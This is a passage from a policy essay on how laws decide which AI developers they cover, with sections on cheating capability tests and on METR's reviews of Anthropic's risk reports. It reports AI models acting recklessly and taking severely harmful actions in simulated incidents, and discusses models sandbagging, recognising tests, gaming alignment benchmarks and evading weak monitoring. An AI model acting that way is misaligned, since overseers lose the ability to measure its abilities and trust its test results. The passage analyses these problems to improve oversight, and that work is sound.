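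The models' own behaviour also mattered. Anthropic judged that they had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and its audits before release had not revealed anything this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The choice of model would therefore have changed the chance of harm under the same faulty setup, so a regulator that supervises companies would still need tests of their models.

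### California, New York and Illinois

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which a law uses a property of a model to decide which companies it covers and then regulates those companies' conduct. Three US states have chosen this approach.

California's SB 53 classifies developers first by training compute and then by revenue, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it) had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

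| | Every frontier developer | Large ones also |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | A basic report on each new model, covering such things as its intended uses and any restrictions | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluations |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | An anonymous internal channel for concerns |
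| Fines under the main penalty clause | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The third-party tests in which Anthropic's incidents occurred would not have required a public report, because under the act, giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. The duty to assess internal use has no such exception and applies even if the company never releases the model. But this duty covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

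An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. The legislature removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and a state agency will instead recommend changes each year.

New York began with a stricter approach. Its original RAISE Act would have prohibited the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops that prohibition and uses California's definitions and both of its thresholds. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, renew it every two years,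 and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act has the same thresholds for compute and revenue. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

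In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) writes that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. This answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's worries, that states would count training compute differently and a model could be covered in one state but not in another. Three sets of officials and courts could still interpret the same words differently, for example on whether to count a training run that failed and had to restart.

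### Michigan's spending test

Michigan's bill sets its thresholds by the dollar value of a developer's computing, not by a compute total or revenue. Under the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), a "large developer" must have developed at least one general-purpose model with computing worth $5 million or more. Within the past 12 months it must also have developed one or more such models with computing worth at least $100 million in total. The bill values the computing at US cloud prices at the time of use, so a company can't get below the thresholds by owning its chips or getting a discount. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) lists no step after the bill's referral to the House Committee on Regulatory Reform in September 2025.

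To compare this with the other thresholds, take a price of about $35 million for 10^26 operations in late 2026, which follows from Heim and Koessler's figures. Michigan's $100 million would then buy

$100 million ÷ $35 million × 10^26 ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Michigan's threshold is higher than California's for a company that trains a single large model, but Michigan adds up all the models a company trains in a year. A company that trained ten models with 3 × 10^25 operations each would have used $105 million of computing and would be covered in Michigan but not in the other three states. As computing gets cheaper, the number of operations that the dollar threshold corresponds to also rises automatically, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The legislature therefore has to revise the threshold less often, although the largest training runs have been growing much faster.

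Large developers in Michigan would publish a report at least every 90 days. For each kind of catastrophic risk, the report would assess whichever of the company's models, released or not, could do the most harm without safeguards. This is close to the regular reporting that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

Their sample threshold is much higher, at $1 billion a year spent on research and development of broadly capable AI. The total includes salaries and experiments as well as computing for finished models, along with money that a company plans to spend in the current year. They say that a legislature could choose another amount or count only computing.

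Counting money has some of the same problems as counting operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide substantial parts of their work if the rules leave out repeated computations and abandoned versions of a model. Michigan's bill refers to the computing for models that a company "has developed", which could exclude failed ones. A total of all research spending would include the failures, but someone would have to decide which engineers' salaries belong to advanced AI and which to the company's other products.

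### Three invented firms

The rules are easier to compare when applied to three example companies. The first is a giant that trains many models. The second is a small laboratory that has found an unusually efficient way to train, and its only model is as good at hacking as the giant's best. The third is a foreign publisher that gives its models away as downloadable weights. It earns only $50 million a year itself but belongs to a large retail group.

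| | Giant | Small laboratory | Foreign publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of largest model | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Computing for all the year's models | $600 million | $14 million | $90 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $12 billion | $80 million | $600 million |
| Yearly revenue, with affiliates | $50 billion | $30 million | $20 billion |

The rules then give these results:

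| Rule | Giant | Small laboratory | Foreign publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | All duties | Missed | All duties, on paper |
| Michigan's bill | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| $1 billion research threshold | Covered | Missed | Missed |

Every rule covers the giant company, but not necessarily all of its models. Suppose the company trains a small version of its best model with 8 × 10^24 operations. In the three states with laws, that version is not a "frontier model", so the company's safety framework need not apply to it, even if it is very good at hacking. Michigan's bill would cover the company's general-purpose models of any size, but the company could exclude those that posed only a limited risk.

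None of the rules covers the small laboratory, even though it has one of the two most dangerous models in the example. The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations would cover it if it offered the model in the EU. If the laboratory had been less efficient and used 1.2 × 10^26 operations for the same model, it would have become a frontier developer in the three states. It would have to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but would not face the fines that apply to large developers. Michigan's rule would still not cover it, because that much computing costs only about $42 million.

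The publisher counts as a large developer in the three states because of its parent's revenue, and publishing weights counts as deployment because it lets other people copy and modify the model. New York also requires a connection with the state, and a New York bank running the model would probably provide one. But it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States, and the weights would stay available anyway. The publisher is $10 million short of Michigan's threshold, so one more medium-sized model that year would put it over.

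Probably none of the rules would cover a start-up that downloaded the publisher's model and trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests. California and New York appear to count only the computing a developer itself used, and this kind of retraining needs very little. SB 1047 would probably have exempted the start-up too, because it set a $10 million minimum for modified versions.

### Dangerous models outside the largest firms

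Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models, but argue that governments have few AI experts and should use them where new abilities appear first. Exempting small companies also leaves start-ups free to experiment. Even if dangerous abilities spread widely, they argue, the leading developers would still create risks of their own and need their own rules.

They admit they have no very good answer for the models that fall outside. If only a few smaller firms had a particular dangerous ability, a second company-based law might cover them. If many had it, governments might restrict who could possess or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly with the help of advanced AI.

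California's legislature made a similar concession in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. That now seems close to happening. If AISI is right that downloadable models are only four to six months behind in hacking, regulating only the largest developers gives a government that long to prepare for each new ability.

One partial remedy is a capability trigger, which would also cover any developer whose model clearly showed a highly dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this might be reasonable but would use it cautiously, because experts disagree about what would count as evidence. The trigger would cover the small laboratory if someone tested its model, but it would also give the laboratory a reason to avoid testing, unless outsiders could do it.

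### What revenue measures

A developer's revenue is weak evidence of how dangerous its models are, since a company may earn $50 billion from advertising and train one mediocre model. The state laws use revenue only to distinguish among developers they already cover because of compute, probably to reserve expensive duties for companies that can afford them. Revenue is a reasonable measure for that purpose, and large companies already calculate it every year.

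A revenue threshold works badly for a company that has plenty of money but no customers. Suppose investors give a new laboratory $3 billion, and it trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations for its own research. With no revenue, it would have only the lighter duties, although it could easily afford the others. It would not have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, even though it uses the model only internally. If it began selling the model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year, it would not become a large developer until January 2028.

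A spending threshold would cover such a laboratory at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version counts planned spending, so it could cover the laboratory before training began. But a company that spends little isn't necessarily harmless. The small laboratory in the example has a model as dangerous as the giant's, though it spends less than 1% as much on research.

### Entrenched firms and corporate restructuring

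Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* raises the concern that large firms can comply with such laws more easily than smaller rivals can. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that took in $500 million and 0.01% for one that took in $50 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high threshold spares small firms the burden altogether. That protects start-ups, but a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million would take on all the heavier duties at once. Phasing in the duties gradually would reduce this problem but make the law more complicated.

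The existing duties are probably too light to entrench anyone. Each large developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it, so a company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. California's fines are also small. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the state's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.002% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion.

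Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, describing a range from disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences of the nuclear industry. Another possibility is a self-regulatory organisation like those in finance, in which an industry body writes binding rules under a government agency's supervision. A proposal published by Lawfare in 2026 would bind every leading developer by such rules, with appeals to the agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, which the proposal aims to prevent through the design of the body's governance and its relationship with the agency. The fear is reasonable because there are so few leading developers that two or three could dominate the membership.

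Companies might also restructure to escape a threshold. A developer with $150 million of computing in Michigan could split the work equally between two subsidiaries, keeping each below $100 million. The bill has no clause that combines the spending of affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as banking law's common-control tests, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms.

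The three state laws count affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid them by putting its research in a subsidiary that earns nothing. They are less uniform about compute. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a sister company uses another 9 × 10^25 on reasoning training. The total is 1.8 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should cover the pair. California's SB 53 does not define the word, so a court might have to decide.

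## Checking that test results can be trusted

Engineers who honestly count a model's training compute should get similar answers, and regulators can use a cloud company's bill to detect a false count. Tests of hacking ability are harder to check because even honest teams may get very different results for the same model, depending on the tools they give it, how long they let it run and whether they notice their own mistakes. A regulator that moves from counting compute to testing therefore relies much more on the testers' skill and honesty.

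Success on a test is also stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a simulated network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may be incapable or may have been tested clumsily or in a hurry. A company that wants to avoid extra duties has little reason to find out which, since a careless test costs less and gives a more convenient result.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. They can word the task better, let the model reason for longer, connect it to tools, allow more attempts or train it further on similar tasks. An attacker with a valuable target may try all of these, so a test that skips them can make a dangerous model look harmless.

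Testers can often detect weak elicitation. Scores may still be rising when the testers stop, as Claude Mythos Preview's were at AISI's token limit, or the transcripts (the records of what a model did) may show the model failing for trivial reasons, as when DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens. Sometimes testers see the problem but can't fix it. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes an Anthropic test of whether that model could carry out harmful actions at the most effective frequency. Anthropic had little confidence in the result because it judged the elicitation too weak, and it had no other test to use.

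A detailed procedure reduces the problem. For their capability index, Hobbhahn and colleagues would have every model reason step by step, with no worked examples in the prompt and the same randomness setting. Models that work as coding agents would get a command line, a Python tool and a precise editing tool. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't ask for the best possible tools because the index only compares models. If every model does a little worse than it could, the ranking may hardly change.

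That reasoning doesn't apply to dangerous-capability tests, where the regulator needs to know whether an attacker could succeed. A margin for error helps. If better tools doubled the last model's success rate within six months of its release, a regulator could treat a measured rate of 12% for the new model as 24%. Choosing the right margin may be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR.

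### Leaked questions

When a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train on them without meaning to. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of the benchmark. It will score

30% + 70% × 60% = 72%.

Those 12 extra points could cause a false alarm on a capability test, and the company has good reason to point out the error. It may not look very hard for the same error on a safety benchmark, where the extra points make the model look safer than it is.

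Testers can detect memorisation by asking new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority keep hidden test sets for this. Companies could then use the public questions for routine tests, and the authority could use the hidden ones for spot checks. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every question the authority sends, so the questions may not stay hidden for long. The authority would then need either its own copy of the model or a steady supply of new questions.

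### Developers who want a low score

Developers normally want to do well on benchmarks, but a law that attaches duties to high scores gives them a reason to do badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe how a developer could make its model worse at everything, make it worse only on the benchmark that lowers the total score most, or run the tests badly on purpose.

The index equation shows how much cheating would be necessary. GPQA-diamond, the set of hard science questions, has the largest weight, 3.27. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total was 1.78 and the illustrative threshold was 0.99, so to get below the threshold on that benchmark alone, its score would have to fall by

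(1.78 − 0.99) / 3.27 = 0.24,

or 24 percentage points. Anyone who knew the model would notice. A model with a total of 1.10 would need to lose only three or four points, which could easily pass for chance.

The cheaper, tiered version of the index is easier to cheat because a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge test, takes no further tests. GPT-4o scored 73.5%, so deliberately lowering its score on that test by nine points would have exempted it from all the others.

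Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations. They argue that precise instructions leave little room to run a question-and-answer test badly, but concede that there is more room in tests of agents. If the regulator got a substantially better result using the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result would count. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage developers from deliberately scoring low, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor product.

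Reputation is a good safeguard for general benchmark results, but it does little to stop companies from understating dangerous abilities, such as assembling viruses. Few customers choose a model for these abilities, and low scores on them are good publicity. The rule about whose result counts also has a gap. A company could openly describe a poor method, and a regulator using the same method would only confirm the poor result. Letting the regulator use better methods would close this gap.

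### Models that hold back

A model might also underperform without its developer wanting it to. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", whether the developer or the model is responsible. To look for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI model review 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests, including some from partly trained versions, according to thezvi.

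The sample of 1,000 transcripts was large enough to include even rare cases of a model holding back. If a model did so in one run out of 200, the chance that the sample would include at least one such run is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%. Recognising such a run is harder. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would hold back without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The newsletter expresses doubt that this will stay true, which seems reasonable, because a model that can fake incompetence may also be able to leave the plan out of its reasoning.

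Other signs can suggest that a test understates a model's ability. Testers need an explanation if the model was better at hacking halfway through training than at the end, or if it fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same type. Further training on the task may also bring out an ability that prompts do not.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than with real users. Testers may find comments in its reasoning that a situation looks artificial, or find that it behaves differently in contrived settings than in realistic ones. This mainly undermines tests of behaviour, such as alignment assessments, which look for signs of aims the developer did not intend.

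Both developers and evaluators take the problem seriously. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game them.

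The value of a clean result depends on how often the test would catch a bad model, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to

(10% × 0.1) / (10% × 0.1 + 90%) = 1.1%.

If the test catches only 20% because models recognize it, the same clean result lowers the chance only to 8.2%, but the test report would look identical in both cases.

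Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building the test from real tasks, with real files and ordinary mistakes. They can also monitor the model in actual use, where there is no test to recognise. Models can also mistake real use for a test. During the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation when it was on the open internet. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real can do harm if it wrongly thinks they are simulated.

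### Chance and small choices

Even a well-run test gives somewhat different results each time. If a model can answer half of all questions of a certain kind, its score on a random set of 200 will usually be between 43% and 57%. Hobbhahn and colleagues ask for the average of three runs on most of their question sets. This reduces the random variation between runs by about 40%, but it doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which questions are in the set.

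A company could exploit this variation without falsifying anything. Suppose a model's score on each of the four benchmarks varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The lowest of ten runs will on average be about three points below the true value. If the company ran each benchmark ten times and submitted only the lowest scores, the model's total on the index would fall by about 0.31, enough to take a model from 1.25 to below the threshold of 0.99. The regulator can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring the company to report every result.

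Differences in method can matter as much as chance. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, a score can change with the order of the answer options or with whether a question is multiple-choice. Anthropic advises testers to report their statistical uncertainty, record their settings so that others can repeat the test, and check AI graders against human experts. These practices are not new in other sciences, and a regulator could require them at little cost.

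### Who does the testing

Most of these remedies require someone other than the developer to check the work. The possible testers have different strengths:

| Tester | Access | Independence | Expertise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including training records and unreleased versions | None | Knows the model best | Lowest, because staff and computers are already in place |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Often deep in one field | Fees, normally from the developer |
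| Independent evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | Better, but relies on the developer's cooperation | High, with few staff | Donations, plus free use of models |
| Government institute | By agreement, unless a law requires it | Strong towards companies, less so towards politicians | Depends on pay and recruitment | Public money |

Developers have most of the expertise and equipment. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway compares AI companies with drug companies, which must run clinical trials under a government framework and can't decide for themselves what counts as proof.

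A specialised contractor can still make basic mistakes, as Anthropic's partner did when it left its hacking tests connected to the internet. But outside checks can help even before they begin. Anthropic found the transcripts that revealed the fourth of Claude's break-ins while gathering records to share with METR.

Independent evaluation takes a lot of skilled work. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, or 44 person-weeks, studying how fast its models are improving, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Repeating the study three times a year at five developers would take 660 person-weeks, or about 14 people working full-time. Any of the leading companies could afford 14 salaries, so the shortage is of qualified people who don't already work for a developer.

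### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times on different terms, so its reviews give a good idea of what outside checking can achieve. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), assesses the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

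Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that it had failed to notice. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

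With the other layers in doubt, the best remaining reason for confidence was that models had limited ability. This is also the easiest part of the argument to test, because testers can see whether a model fails a hard task but can't observe its aims directly. The results are reliable only if the model isn't deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) and the testers elicit its full ability. Even then, a more capable model may remove the reassurance altogether, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before means this could happen sooner.

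The November study gave METR much more information, with access to internal data, interviews with employees and a private version of the risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But the better access led to a more specific disagreement, because METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

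Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but the terms had improved in one respect because METR could now disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence about its speed of progress. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said this evidence could have helped competitors. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's account of it.

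There is disagreement about whether METR's evaluations can be relied on. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

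METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that it can disagree with the company, but they don't show what it would do if a harsher verdict put its access at risk. The objection about staff is harder to answer. Anthropic has since agreed to give six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the step but says six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

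### Trust but verify

State laws are beginning to add legal duties to these private arrangements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the approach behind California's SB 53. The state lets developers design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to publish evidence about them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. This approach is meant to help legislatures, which risk locking in bad rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait.

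So far the approach has produced more trust than verification, and the Carnegie team says California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. The shortage of independent experts also affects the Carnegie report. The report discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit of large developers every year from 2028. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily. Auditors could also repeat a sample of the tests with their own prompts and tools, which would catch much of the weak elicitation and selective reporting described above.

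A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, separates these two jobs. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes its main provisions. Large developers would be audited each year on whether they follow their frameworks. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed private assessor to judge whether the framework is adequate. The Department of Commerce would license the assessors, and the bill addresses their conflicts of interest.

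The newsletter warns that only a handful of firms may qualify, which could leave a new developer waiting months for an appointment. There would be even fewer customers than assessors, so an assessor might also hesitate to fail a company that provides half its income. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated these problems, since the bill would have government auditors examine the assessor market each year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory review by a government agency, which would avoid the assessors' financial conflict of interest but require a large expert staff.

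### Voluntary government testing

For now, governments mostly test models with their developers' permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the federal government, works through voluntary agreements and focuses on national security risks. The classified cyber test under the June executive order is also voluntary for developers.

Government institutes can be expert and demanding testers, as AISI showed with its Zero Energy range. But companies give them access to models voluntarily and can withhold it. Anthropic decided not to give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, so a regulator relying on AISI's results would have had none for that model on the day it came out. Voluntary testing is also likely to miss the models that most need it, because developers have less reason to take part when they have more to hide.

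### Amodei's November plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants outside testing to be compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements, which would apply only to the leading developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
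- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
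- A qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set capability thresholds, and a developer could not pass them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no figures.

Compulsory access would prevent a developer from sending its evaluators away, but it would not create more evaluators or settle how to measure misalignment. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that talk of auditing is premature while companies make few claims precise enough for an auditor to prove wrong. Companies could start to fix this without a law by stating in advance which test result would change their minds.

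Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar responded by calling again for a ban. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its largest firms gain control of the rules and use them for their own benefit.

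The charge is worth taking seriously because Anthropic would help shape rules that it can satisfy more easily than most newcomers can, and many of the experts who might enforce them have worked with it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, also discusses a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

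Under the November plan, unlike that draft, regulators could stop Anthropic's own models, even during training, and states could pass stricter laws. The plan would also exempt smaller companies, so it would be poorly suited to keeping them out of the market. The greater risk of capture probably comes from letting developers choose and pay their assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to please them. A legislature could reduce that risk by having the agency assign the assessors and pay them from a fee on all the leading developers.

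## Combining the measures in one rule

Compute, benchmark scores, dangerous-capability tests, user numbers and company size each miss something that another would catch, so most serious proposals use more than one. A legislature must decide which measures to use and what combination of results should create a legal duty.

### Four kinds of threshold

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues has a chapter on this choice. It sorts thresholds by what they measure and gives a parallel for each from an older field of law:

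| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with up to ten employees from keeping injury logs |
| Cost | Training compute | Some kinds of plant need a US permit if they emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
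| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users |

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law. Legislators who want to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they want to discourage people from misusing a model's hacking skills, they should look at tests of hacking. If they worry about disruption across society, they should count the model's users.

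The choice of measure may then change depending on how early the figure is known, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. No measure is best on all three. Compute is known first, test results later, and user numbers last. Outsiders need records from the data centre to check compute. Experts disagree about test methods, but anyone with access to the model can repeat a test.

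Without outside checks, companies may decide for themselves whether a law covers them. If most companies then do nothing, nobody can tell which are exempt and which are breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning of this problem.

They advise against general measures of company size. Anthropic and OpenAI may count as small by number of employees, while a huge company in another industry would be covered as soon as it experimented with AI. A threshold based on AI spending largely avoids this problem. They would not use compute alone, but think it may work best as a first filter. They think thresholds based on risk tests and observed impact seem promising, but ask which tests are trustworthy enough. Commenters on their draft disagreed about whether to keep compute thresholds, though everyone who discussed these thresholds accepted that they have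 significant flaws.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds the same lack of agreement in the research literature. It suggests rules that use both compute and test results, which might do better in some respects without doing worse in others. Whether they do depends on how they combine the two measures.

### All, any or a weighted score

A rule can require a model to meet every condition, or only one of several, or it can add the results into a weighted score. Suppose that two measures each flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated. The numbers are invented:

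| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures must flag the model | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| Either measure is enough | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% |

A rule that covers only models exceeding both thresholds misses more risky models than one that covers models exceeding either, but it raises fewer false alarms. Accepting either measure helps less if the two tend to miss the same models. Compute and a benchmark index both track general ability, so a small model trained only for hacking could fall below both thresholds. Combining compute with a short hacking test would therefore work better than combining it with a second measure of general ability.

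South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines measures in two ways. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a model's developer has special safety duties only if the model meets all three of these conditions: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, state-of-the-art technology, and the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. But a foreign company with no Korean address must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. Requiring only one threshold suits this lighter duty, since appointing a representative costs little.

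The IAPP article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* objects that very few models will ever reach 10^26 operations. That looks doubtful, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that 81 models would do so by the end of 2028. The requirement that a model use state-of-the-art technology is likely to exclude more models than the compute threshold in the long run, because a dangerous model stops meeting that requirement when better ones appear.

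The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill that would license private assessors, also combines several conditions. To count as "large", a developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous 36 months, it must also have had both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. A discussion draft had set the revenue threshold at $500 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The lower threshold lets the bill cover a laboratory that spends heavily and sells little. But because the bill requires both revenue and spending, it would still leave out the invented laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue. Requiring either one would cover that laboratory, along with every frontier developer with revenue above $50 million.

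The bill requires the official in charge to set thresholds that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others. But the official can only raise the thresholds, which can exempt developers who were wrongly covered but can't add those who were wrongly left out. The bill has not passed, and Representative Trahan was reworking it in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

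### Watson's weighted score

A weighted score avoids the all-or-any choice by letting a high result on one measure make up for a low result on another. Watson (2025), in *Beyond Compute*, proposes one with 13 dimensions. An assessor gives a model 0 to 10 points on each, multiplies the points by the weight and adds up the results, so the maximum is 10. Here are the weights, grouped by subject:

| Subject | Dimensions | Combined weight |
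|---|---|---|
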